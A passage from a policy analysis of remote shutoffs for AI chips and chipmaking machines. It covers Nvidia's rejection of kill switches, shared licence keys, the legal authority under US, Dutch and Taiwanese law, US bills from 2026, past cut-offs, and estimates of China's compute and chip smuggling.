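Nvidia rejects all such controls. China's internet regulator had accused the company of building kill switches and tracking functions into its products (heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*). In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., issued a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia published it in English and Chinese, and used it to urge American politicians to drop their proposals for such controls (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

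Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure. He says good security relies on several layers, so that no single flaw can shut down a system. A kill switch, by contrast, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He points out that Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. He also warns that customers would lose trust in American technology, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

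His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the built-in government access undermined users' confidence.

Smartphone owners can already lock or erase a lost phone remotely, but Reber says this feature is different because it is optional and the user controls it. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) adds that companies can patch a software flaw once it is found, but they can't patch a backdoor fixed in the hardware.

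Much of this is persuasive, although Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome. Petrie's embedded design would build the authorizer's public key permanently into the circuitry. If someone stole the matching private key, the vendor could not replace the public key in chips it had already sold. But Nvidia's own products have not fully matched its statement. Customers can avoid its expiring virtual-GPU licences by using whole GPUs, but buyers of the RTX 3060 could not decline the mining limiter.

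The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker because Clipper let officials read private messages, while a licence authorizer can stop a chip but cannot access its data. In a December 2024 paper, CNAS agreed that Clipper was a bad design but contrasted it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops. The Secure Enclave allows only legitimate software to start the device, which protects the owner and deters theft.

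The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes Nvidia's own distinction to argue that software for checking a chip's location is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch if the owner controls it and it cannot disable anything. This is a good defence of tools such as Fleet Intelligence, but it doesn't apply to a licence whose purpose is to stop the chip.

### Shared keys and open designs

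Nvidia's "single point of failure" could refer to either the theft or the loss of the signing key. Anyone with a stolen copy could unlock the chips, and if every copy were destroyed, all the chips would eventually stop. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together.

The number of signatures required determines which accident is more likely. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* authorizers, a thief has to steal *k* keys, and *n − k + 1* authorizers have to refuse before the chips stop. With five authorizers, the possibilities include:

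| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the fullest discussion of how states could share this power, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They point out that if a licence from any one major state is enough to keep chips running, disabling someone's chips effectively requires all of those states to agree. But they would require every major state to approve changes to the chips' firmware. Each version would expire after one to three months, so that owners had to install the next one.

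A state could then threaten to let everyone's chips lock down unless it got its way. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly removed the lock from its own chips, since it could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let one state, or a majority, extend the existing version. But with three states and majority rule, two could act together against the third. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep some of its own data centres on the old ones.

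Ansari is more sceptical about sharing control, and rates the idea of requiring several parties to approve a training run as "speculative", the lowest category. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

Making the lock's design public is meant to address the concern about trust, because foreign engineers can then check it for hidden functions. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the engineers could miss a very subtle weakness, and suggest that rival countries develop the lock together and justify each choice to one another. They also considered having each side build the protections for the other side's chips, but rejected this for the part that checks licences, because the builder could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other side.

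Customers would also need to know that the factory had followed the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose international monitoring of production and detailed testing of one device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of testing at least one of them would be

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

These safeguards create a problem for a government that wants to stop a rival's chips. If any one of several states can renew licences, and the rival or one of its allies is among them, the rival's chips will keep running. If every state has to sign, the rival can retaliate by stopping everyone else's chips. Leaving the rival out would make control one-sided again, but it would also give the rival a strong reason to refuse chips with this mechanism.

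## Who can order a shutdown, and what past cut-offs achieved

A vendor that can shut down a machine remotely still needs a legal basis for doing so. Export-control law mainly lets governments forbid actions such as selling a machine, shipping a spare part or repairing a fault. It gives them a much weaker basis for ordering a vendor to switch off a machine that the customer already owns.

Withdrawing service is legally simpler than shutting a machine down remotely. If the United States forbids ASML to service a fab and the Netherlands allows it, ASML can obey both governments by not servicing the fab. But if one government orders ASML to shut a machine down and another forbids it, the company has to disobey one of them.

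### What a vendor may do on its own

A vendor that disabled a customer's machine without permission might be committing a crime. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan all punish people who deliberately disrupt someone else's computer without authorization. The owner's consent would remove this legal risk. If a TSMC fab were occupied, TSMC would still lawfully own the machines inside and could ask ASML to lock them. A Chinese company that had bought its DUV machines legally would not ask for this.

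ASML's contracts with TSMC are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether they mention a shutoff. Equipment makers usually sell the machine but only license its software, and the licence often ends if the customer breaks its terms. Ending the licence makes further use unlawful, though that is unlikely to deter an invader, and it doesn't automatically entitle the vendor to send a damaging command. Contracts also commonly excuse a vendor that fails to perform because a government has forbidden it, so a company that withdraws its engineers under a government order is better protected than one that acts on its own judgement.

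American commercial law includes one explicit right to disable equipment. Under section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, once a borrower defaults, the creditor may disable equipment that secures the debt. A vendor that had financed a customer's AI chips might use this right if the customer stopped paying, but not against a customer that had paid in full.

### What each government could order

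The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS require licences for American goods, software and technology. The foreign direct product rule extends this power to many products that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, which can take effect on receipt.

American citizens and residents who work for foreign companies have to follow some of these rules too. When BIS restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, ASML told its US staff within days to stop serving customers in China. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to service an item they know was exported illegally. Nvidia could face penalties for supporting a smuggled GPU, but the regulation does not require it to disable the GPU.

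A president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to order a vendor to carry out a shutdown. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president may "direct and compel" certain dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Read broadly, this power could cover an order to Nvidia to disable a rival's chips. No president is publicly known to have used it that way, and Nvidia could argue in court that the law does not cover disabling goods it has already sold. ASML is harder for Washington to command because it is Dutch, although it depends on American suppliers and on its own subsidiary Cymer, which makes light sources in San Diego.

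The Dutch government already decides whether ASML may supply parts and updates for export-controlled machines. Its power to compel a shutoff is less certain, but it can intervene in a company in an emergency without passing a new law. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. The order let him block or reverse the company's decisions, and he suspended it 50 days later. But the act exists to keep essential goods available, so a court might reject it as a basis for disabling machines.

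Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC's buildings and staff. The president can issue an emergency decree with the cabinet's agreement, but must submit it to the legislature for approval within ten days. Such a decree might order TSMC to stop its machines or open a connection for ASML, but it could not bind ASML's engineers in the Netherlands. Taiwan might also object to an ally's plan. In May 2023, after a US congressman publicly raised the idea of blowing up TSMC's plants, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

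A rival's own government would try to prevent a shutoff. China could order its fabs to disconnect their machines, or its data centres to refuse a firmware update, and it would have much more practical power over both than any foreign court would.

### When governments disagree or have only hours

The Netherlands and the United States are already arguing over who may decide about servicing. The proposed MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment in China. The Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, promised to do everything they could to get the proposal scrapped (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). The European trade commissioner,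 Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions instead of imposing them on one another.

The European Union could go beyond protest by using its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added a US export control to that list, ASML could no longer satisfy both the US and the EU by withholding service.

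Governments have spent months on this dispute, but an invasion might leave them only hours. Suppose that a shutoff in Taiwan needs the agreement of the Dutch government, Taiwan's government, ASML and TSMC, and that each has a 90% chance of agreeing within six hours. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four agree in time is

*0.9⁴ ≈ 66%*

If each has only a 70% chance, the combined chance falls to 24%. In practice, the decisions would influence one another. An unmistakable attack might persuade everyone at once, while a blockade or a military exercise that looked like an invasion could make them all hesitate.

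The governments could improve these odds by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a shutoff and who could order it. Bloomberg's sources described ASML's reassurance to Dutch officials but did not mention such an agreement or say who could order a shutoff. If an agreement exists, the parties have good reason to keep it secret.

### The three bills in the US defence package

American lawmakers had moved by July 2026 to extend controls over both chips and machines by adding three bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders later agreed to include them, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed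 on 3 December. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The bills had not become law by 8 December. That day IO+ reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until 2027, because Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered it too broad and wanted changes first. Congress was aiming to pass the defence bill before the end of the year.

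#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict the servicing of machines already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described a version that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines there and put as much as $9 billion in sales at risk. Negotiators have since softened the servicing rules, and Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools.

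The version that Baumgartner (2026) proposed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, shows how Washington would claim this authority over a Dutch company. US officials would first list the most important equipment and fabs and ask allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's equipment. These could cover a foreign machine that contains any amount of controlled American content, or chips presumably designed or made with American technology. An ASML machine would almost certainly qualify.

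The department would also send letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers, explaining their obligations and the penalties for breaking the rules. If it could not restrict a machine directly, it could restrict the use of essential American components in it.

Allies would have 240 days to adopt the controls under the June text, with a possible 60-day extension, or 150 days under the later version, according to press reports. Even after the rules took effect, refusing to license servicing would stop machines only gradually.

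#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would help the US government find chips that smugglers have diverted. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three bills, said its aim is that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (Faisal). Under the version in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the commerce secretary would choose which checks to require, such as inspections, and could record each exported chip's location and user.

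The requirement would begin within a year of the law's passage and apply to chips when they are exported or transferred abroad. A first version from May 2025 allowed only 180 days, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so smugglers might have time to move the evidence.

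That first version came closer to creating a kill switch. It would have required the commerce secretary to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to develop requirements for any mechanism the study identified (Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025)). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, argued that manufacturers would in effect have to install a kill switch, which attackers could exploit. The clause called only for a study, but the critics had reason to worry about what might follow.

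The June 2026 text drops that clause and adds that nothing in the section directs the secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

This wording still does not ban kill switches. The secretary "may" require improved security mechanisms later, and the text preserves the Commerce Department's other export-control powers. A future secretary could argue that Congress had declined to require a kill switch but had not forbidden one. Nvidia would answer that Congress mentioned kill switches to keep them out of the programme, which seems the more natural reading. Foster's planned bill to require a licence for operating advanced GPUs also suggests that supporters of stricter controls do not expect to get them from this bill.

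#### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act concerns export licences, which permit companies to ship chips and have no technical connection to the expiring licences that could control a chip's operation. According to Faisal, the December version would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block export licences for other advanced chips.

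*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), a related text from June, would terminate existing licences for chip exports to those countries. A Chinese company would lose any shipment it was waiting for but could keep using chips it had already installed, because the licensing provisions contain no power to recall or disable delivered hardware.

| | What it controls | Effect on equipment already delivered | Power to disable? |
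|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Owners may lose repairs, parts and support | No |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking or inspection of exported AI chips | Little, unless someone exports or transfers the chips again | No, and the June text says it does not direct anyone to require a kill switch |
| AI Overwatch Act | Exports of advanced AI chips | None on chips a customer already has in its own data centre | No |

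### Cutting off rented chips

Chips that a rival rents are much easier to cut off than chips it owns. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would also target Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department addressed remote access in its own rule in November 2026.

Export law was hard to apply to this practice because a customer in China can use a GPU in Malaysia without anyone shipping the chip to China. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity alone was not an export. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they might still need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

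The data centre's operator can suspend an account within minutes, cutting the customer off from the computing power and perhaps the data stored with it. Identifying the customer is difficult, because it might rent through a front company. It might also move to an operator that ignores American rules.

### Chip-design software in China, 2025

The fastest recent use of US export controls against Chinese chipmaking targeted electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design and check chips. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens dominate the market. On 23 May 2025 BIS sent Cadence a letter requiring a licence for EDA exports to China. Synopsys reported receiving its own letter on 29 May, and by the next day it had told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders.

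The companies could close support websites and withhold downloads almost immediately. But engineers usually run EDA programs on their own computers, using licence files that remain valid until a set date. These licences typically last about three years. If they expired evenly over that time, the share expiring during the 40 days after the first letter would be

*40 ÷ 1,095 ≈ 3.7%*

Most Chinese design teams could therefore keep using the versions they already had. New projects would have been harder, because they might need additional licences, updated files for a fab's latest process or help with a fault. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean offered alternatives, but these covered only parts of the work of designing advanced digital chips.

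The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 2 July as part of a trade agreement with China. Synopsys expected to take about three business days to restore access in its systems. In September it told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip designs in China and contributed to weak sales of its ready-made circuit designs. A cut-off of less than six weeks thus delayed some future chips but did not disable the software that most customers were already using.

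### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025

Microsoft's action against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, was closer to a remote shutoff. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company four days later. Employees lost access to email and the Teams messaging system. Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

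Microsoft is an American company and Nayara an Indian one, and Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft still had a strong reason to comply with EU sanctions because of its large European business. A government without clear authority over either party can sometimes bring about a cut-off if the vendor fears losing access to that government's market.

Nayara moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff and took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, eight days after suspending them, and said it was talking to the EU about continuing service. Losing email disrupted the company's offices, but the refinery kept operating because its processing equipment did not depend on Microsoft's servers. The sanctions themselves did make it harder to ship and sell fuel.

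The court case also suggests that a cut-off against a lawful customer may not last, because Nayara could hire lawyers, find another supplier and go to court in a country where Microsoft wanted to keep doing business. A government that wanted a longer cut-off would have to give the vendor a firm order and probably protect it against the customer's legal claims.

### Stolen John Deere machines, 2022

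The clearest example of remotely disabling physical equipment comes from the war in Ukraine. On 1 May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. The thieves took some more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found they could not start the machines because someone had locked them remotely.

CNN's account came from an unnamed local businessman who knew about the theft. He did not say exactly when the lock took effect, so it could have worked within minutes of a command or at any time during the journey. The thefts spanned several weeks, which gave the dealer much more time to respond than ASML might have in an invasion. The machines also had satellite navigation, so the dealer could track them.

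The thieves were reportedly consulting people in Russia about bypassing the lock, and could have sold the machines for parts if that failed. It is not publicly known whether they ever got the machines running. Outsiders have managed to get around some of Deere's controls. In 2017 journalists reported that American farmers were buying cracked Deere software from Ukraine to make their own repairs. In August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed he could take full control of a Deere touchscreen, although this did not prove he could undo a remote lock.

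The dealer was the rightful owner of the machines and wanted them disabled, so the lock raised none of the legal problems that Nayara's case did. TSMC and ASML would be in a similar position if China captured a fab, but the occupiers would know that a shutoff was possible and would have far better engineers than the thieves in Chechnya.

| | Time to effect | Workaround | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
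| Chip-design software | Sales and support stopped within about a week of the first letter | Installed copies and, for some tasks, Chinese software | The US lifted the restrictions after 40 days, and access took a few more days to restore |
| Nayara Energy | Microsoft suspended services four days after the sanctions | A local email provider | Microsoft restored services after eight days |
| John Deere machines | Before the thieves could use them in Chechnya; the exact time is unknown | Attempts to bypass the lock, or selling parts | None publicly known |

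The effect of a cut-off depended heavily on whether the customer still relied on the vendor's computers. Nayara's email ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could stop it directly, as a cloud company could stop a rival's rented GPUs. A GPU in the rival's own data centre is more like installed EDA software. To stop it as completely as the stolen farm machines were stopped, Nvidia would need a lock already in place, and someone with the authority to use it would have to decide to do so in time.

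## What a shutdown would do to a rival's compute over time

A government with clear authority to order a shutdown would still have to choose between stopping the fabs and stopping the chips. Stopping the fabs would have little effect on a rival for a few months but a very large one after two years. Stopping the chips by refusing licences can work within weeks, but only on chips that contain a lock.

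### Stopping the fabs

Suppose that a rival's installed stock normally grows by a factor *G* each year, and that chips already in production keep arriving for *L* months after the fabs stop. If no chips fail, the rival's stock a year later is

*G^(L/12)*

times what it was at the start, instead of *G* times. With illustrative values of *G* = 2.3 and *L* = 4, the rival has 1.32 times its starting stock, which is 57% of what it would have had.

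Current figures are slightly worse for the rival. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Its estimate that fabs make a processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships puts *L* at 3.7 months. The rival then has

*2.6^(3.7/12) ≈ 1.34*

times its starting stock, or 52% of what it would have had. Faster growth makes the loss larger. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, which would leave the rival with 44%. Installation time works the other way, because chips already delivered are still waiting to go into data centres. If installation takes two months, *L* rises to 5.7 and the rival keeps 61% of the capacity it expected to have running.

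Some chips will also fail, but nobody has published a reliable yearly rate. In 2024 Meta reported about 220 failures of GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, a rate of about 9% of the chips a year. Many of those chips probably worked again after a reset or repair, so 9% likely overstates permanent losses for a company with Nvidia's support, though it may be more realistic for an owner without that support.

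| Time after the fabs stop | Stock without a halt | Stock with a halt and 9% yearly failures | Share of expected stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.24 | 98% |
| 6 months | 1.61 | 1.28 | 79% |
| 1 year | 2.60 | 1.22 | 47% |
| 2 years | 6.76 | 1.11 | 16% |

The rival would lose much more compute from missed growth than from chip failures. After one year it would have 52% of its expected stock if no chips failed, and 41% if chips failed at a rate of 20% a year.

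The effect is larger for running AI agents, because new chips are especially good at it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. With *G* = 4.6, a year after losing new supply, a rival would have 35% of the agent capacity it had expected, even if no chips failed.

The chips in the pipeline postpone the delay but do not shorten it. Deliveries continue for the first four months of a one-year halt, so the rival is about eight months behind schedule when the fabs restart. The pipeline is then empty, and new chips take another 16 weeks to ship. By then the rival is a full year behind, and it loses more time if the fabs need weeks to get their machines working properly again.

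### Refusing licences

If a fraction *p* of a rival's capacity is in chips that stop working when their licences expire, refusing to renew those licences leaves the rival with 1 − *p* of its capacity. With 14-day licences, that takes two weeks. At present *p* is zero, because nobody sells AI chips with such a lock.

Suppose that all of a rival's new chips had contained the lock for one year, while its stock grew 2.6-fold. Then

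*p = 1 − 1/2.6 ≈ 62%*

and the refusal would leave the rival with 38% of its capacity. With the failure rate in the table, a halt at the fabs would need about 14 months to push a rival that far below its expected stock.

In effect, the refusal returns the rival to the stock it had before its first locked chip arrived. If the locks had been in use for two years, the rival would lose two years' growth. A rival that had bought only a few locked chips would lose very little.

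Licences could be unusually effective against smuggled chips. A buyer who got a locked GPU through a front company could not easily ask for a renewal without revealing where the chip was. But this would apply only to chips smuggled after the locks came into use.

### A Western company or an allied country

A leading AI company that lost its supply of new chips could take over existing ones from other users. Epoch AI points out that the top AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. If TSMC stopped supplying everyone, the richest laboratories could outbid other customers for rented chips. A smaller company, or a government without its own data centres, might lose capacity it already rented.

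The halt would also take time to affect the size of the models such a company could train. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum at the usual precision, repeating that run there would take

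*(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (700,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days*

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. A run five times as large would take the data centre about 100 days, which is still practical. A run 25 times as large would take about 17 months. A company with a data centre of this size could probably train its next generation of models during a halt at the fabs, but would struggle to train the one after that. While training, it would have less capacity to serve customers.

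An allied country is more exposed to refused licences than China is, because it buys the newest American chips openly and would probably accept a lock as a condition of sale. If most of its capacity were in locked chips, it could lose the ability to train large models within two weeks. It could keep running finished models on its older chips, but for far fewer users.

### Where China gets its compute

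ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) is the most detailed public breakdown. It adds up every source of chips and estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's total. A second ChinaTalk article independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from the compute that Chinese AI models require.

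| Source | H100-equivalents | Share | What a supplier could do to the existing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 25% | Nothing from outside China, since Huawei controls the firmware |
| Other Chinese chips | 203,000 | 7% | Nothing from outside China |
| Legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips | 460,000 | 16% | Withhold updates and support, but not stop the chips |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | Very little, since Nvidia already refuses to support them |
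| Rented chips in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 36% | The data centre's operator can close the account |

None of the switches in today's hardware would therefore stop any of the 64% that is inside China. The remaining 36%, which is rented, is easy to cut off, but its size is the least certain estimate in the table. ChinaTalk estimates that there are between 600,000 and 1.8 million rented chips, which would be between a quarter and a half of the total if the other estimates are right.

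The legally bought chips are more useful than you would expect from their share. About half of that capacity comes from roughly 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 counts as only 15% of an H100 because it calculates slowly, but it has a lot of fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. China could therefore keep serving AI to many users on chips that would contribute little to training.

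ChinaTalk did not include orders for Nvidia's more powerful H200 still awaiting approval. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

Other estimates of the chips inside China are similar. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, about 3% of the world's stock, brings the share to about 8%. ChinaTalk's figures come to 9% without the rented chips.

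### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to its assumption that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. If Epoch AI's figure replaced ChinaTalk's, smuggled chips would make up 22% of China's compute and rented chips 34%.

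Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as having left legitimate supply chains, and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of these. American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling.

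The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handled. It gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about what reporters and investigators missed. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. Many of the allegations also remain unproven. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, for example, has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

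Trade statistics suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's *No Red Flags* (2026) found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years combined.

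These trade categories also include ordinary servers, which are legal to export. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must contain AI chips, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They also report, based on supply-chain data they sell to subscribers, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling and other overheads, it would power about a million H100s. Jensen Huang has acknowledged that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

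Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legal ones. Nvidia told Gerut that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" because Nvidia does not service diverted systems. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Many of the chips also arrived in small lots, and 100,000 chips spread evenly across a hundred buildings are much harder to use for one training run than the same number in a single data centre.

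### Which cut-offs would slow China

The United States is already moving to restrict Chinese firms' use of rented chips. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc) reported that an American agency was mapping the legal rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict them, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries where the risk of diversion is high, most of them in Southeast Asia, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

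The first effects appeared within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. The million rented H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate may therefore already be shrinking, without anyone using a hardware switch. But they also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

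Losing access to a large foreign data centre could interrupt a training run as well as services for users. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but the engineers supervising them can be thousands of kilometres away. ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips are much use for large-scale training because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres, but this seems too pessimistic. The delay matters if a company spreads one run over several distant sites.

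Huawei could not replace the lost capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If the world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year and grew 2.6-fold, and Nvidia supplied two thirds of the increase, Huawei's output would be below

*20 million × 1.6 × ⅔ × 4% ≈ 850,000*

Replacing a million rented H100-equivalents would take Huawei's entire production for more than a year. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, and it still relies partly on foreign memory from stockpiles and smugglers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it can use only Chinese memory. At 1% of Nvidia's 2026 volume, replacing the rented chips would take almost five years. Cutting off Huawei's foreign memory would slow its production more than any shutoff switch in an EUV machine,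 since Huawei's manufacturers do not use EUV.

A halt at TSMC would affect China's compute only by cutting off its supply of new foreign chips. Smugglers and foreign data centres would run out of new Nvidia chips after about four months, while Chinese fabs continued to supply Huawei. If vendors stopped servicing the DUV machines in those fabs, production would slow only gradually.

Rhodium Group has modelled stricter enforcement short of a halt, in which the United States restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for H200 exports. American compute in 2027 would then be 12 times the total available to Chinese firms, instead of 6 times. If China's compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, halving it amounts to a delay of about nine months. By 2030 the ratio depends mostly on Chinese manufacturing, rising to 17 if domestic production grows slowly but falling to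 5 if it grows quickly.

China could still train large models after losing all its rented chips. With 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, a run the size of Grok 4's would take

*(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days*

and China has about 18 times that capacity at home. Concentrating it is harder. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies could therefore repeat last year's largest known training runs, but they would find it difficult to keep up with runs that grow fivefold every year. They would also have to share the remaining chips between training and their existing users.

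### If an invader held TSMC's fabs

Stopping the EUV machines would matter most if China captured the fabs intact, because even a short period of production would add a lot to China's compute. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's stock of AI compute grows by about 8% a month. China has about 10% of that stock at home, so one month of TSMC's normal AI output could increase its domestic compute by about 80%.

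China would be very unlikely to get that much. It would probably be short of high-bandwidth memory, and the machines might already be breaking down without ASML's help.

A shutoff would do nothing about processors that TSMC had already made. With about eight weeks between fabrication and packaging, the unpackaged processors in Taiwan at any time would correspond to

*2.6^(16/52) − 2.6^(8/52) ≈ 1.34 − 1.16 = 18%*

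of the world's installed stock. That is almost twice what China has at home. An occupier that had stockpiled enough memory and could run TSMC's packaging lines might turn some of them into working AI chips without using a lithography machine at all. TSMC's staff would have to remove or destroy the processors to prevent this.

For everyone else, an occupation would be worse than a halt that affected only lithography. The packaging lines in Taiwan would stop too, so *L* would fall from 16 weeks to about eight. A year later, TSMC's customers would have 45% of the compute they had expected instead of 52%, before counting failures. A blockade that trapped finished chips on the island could reduce that share further.

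### Who else loses when TSMC stops

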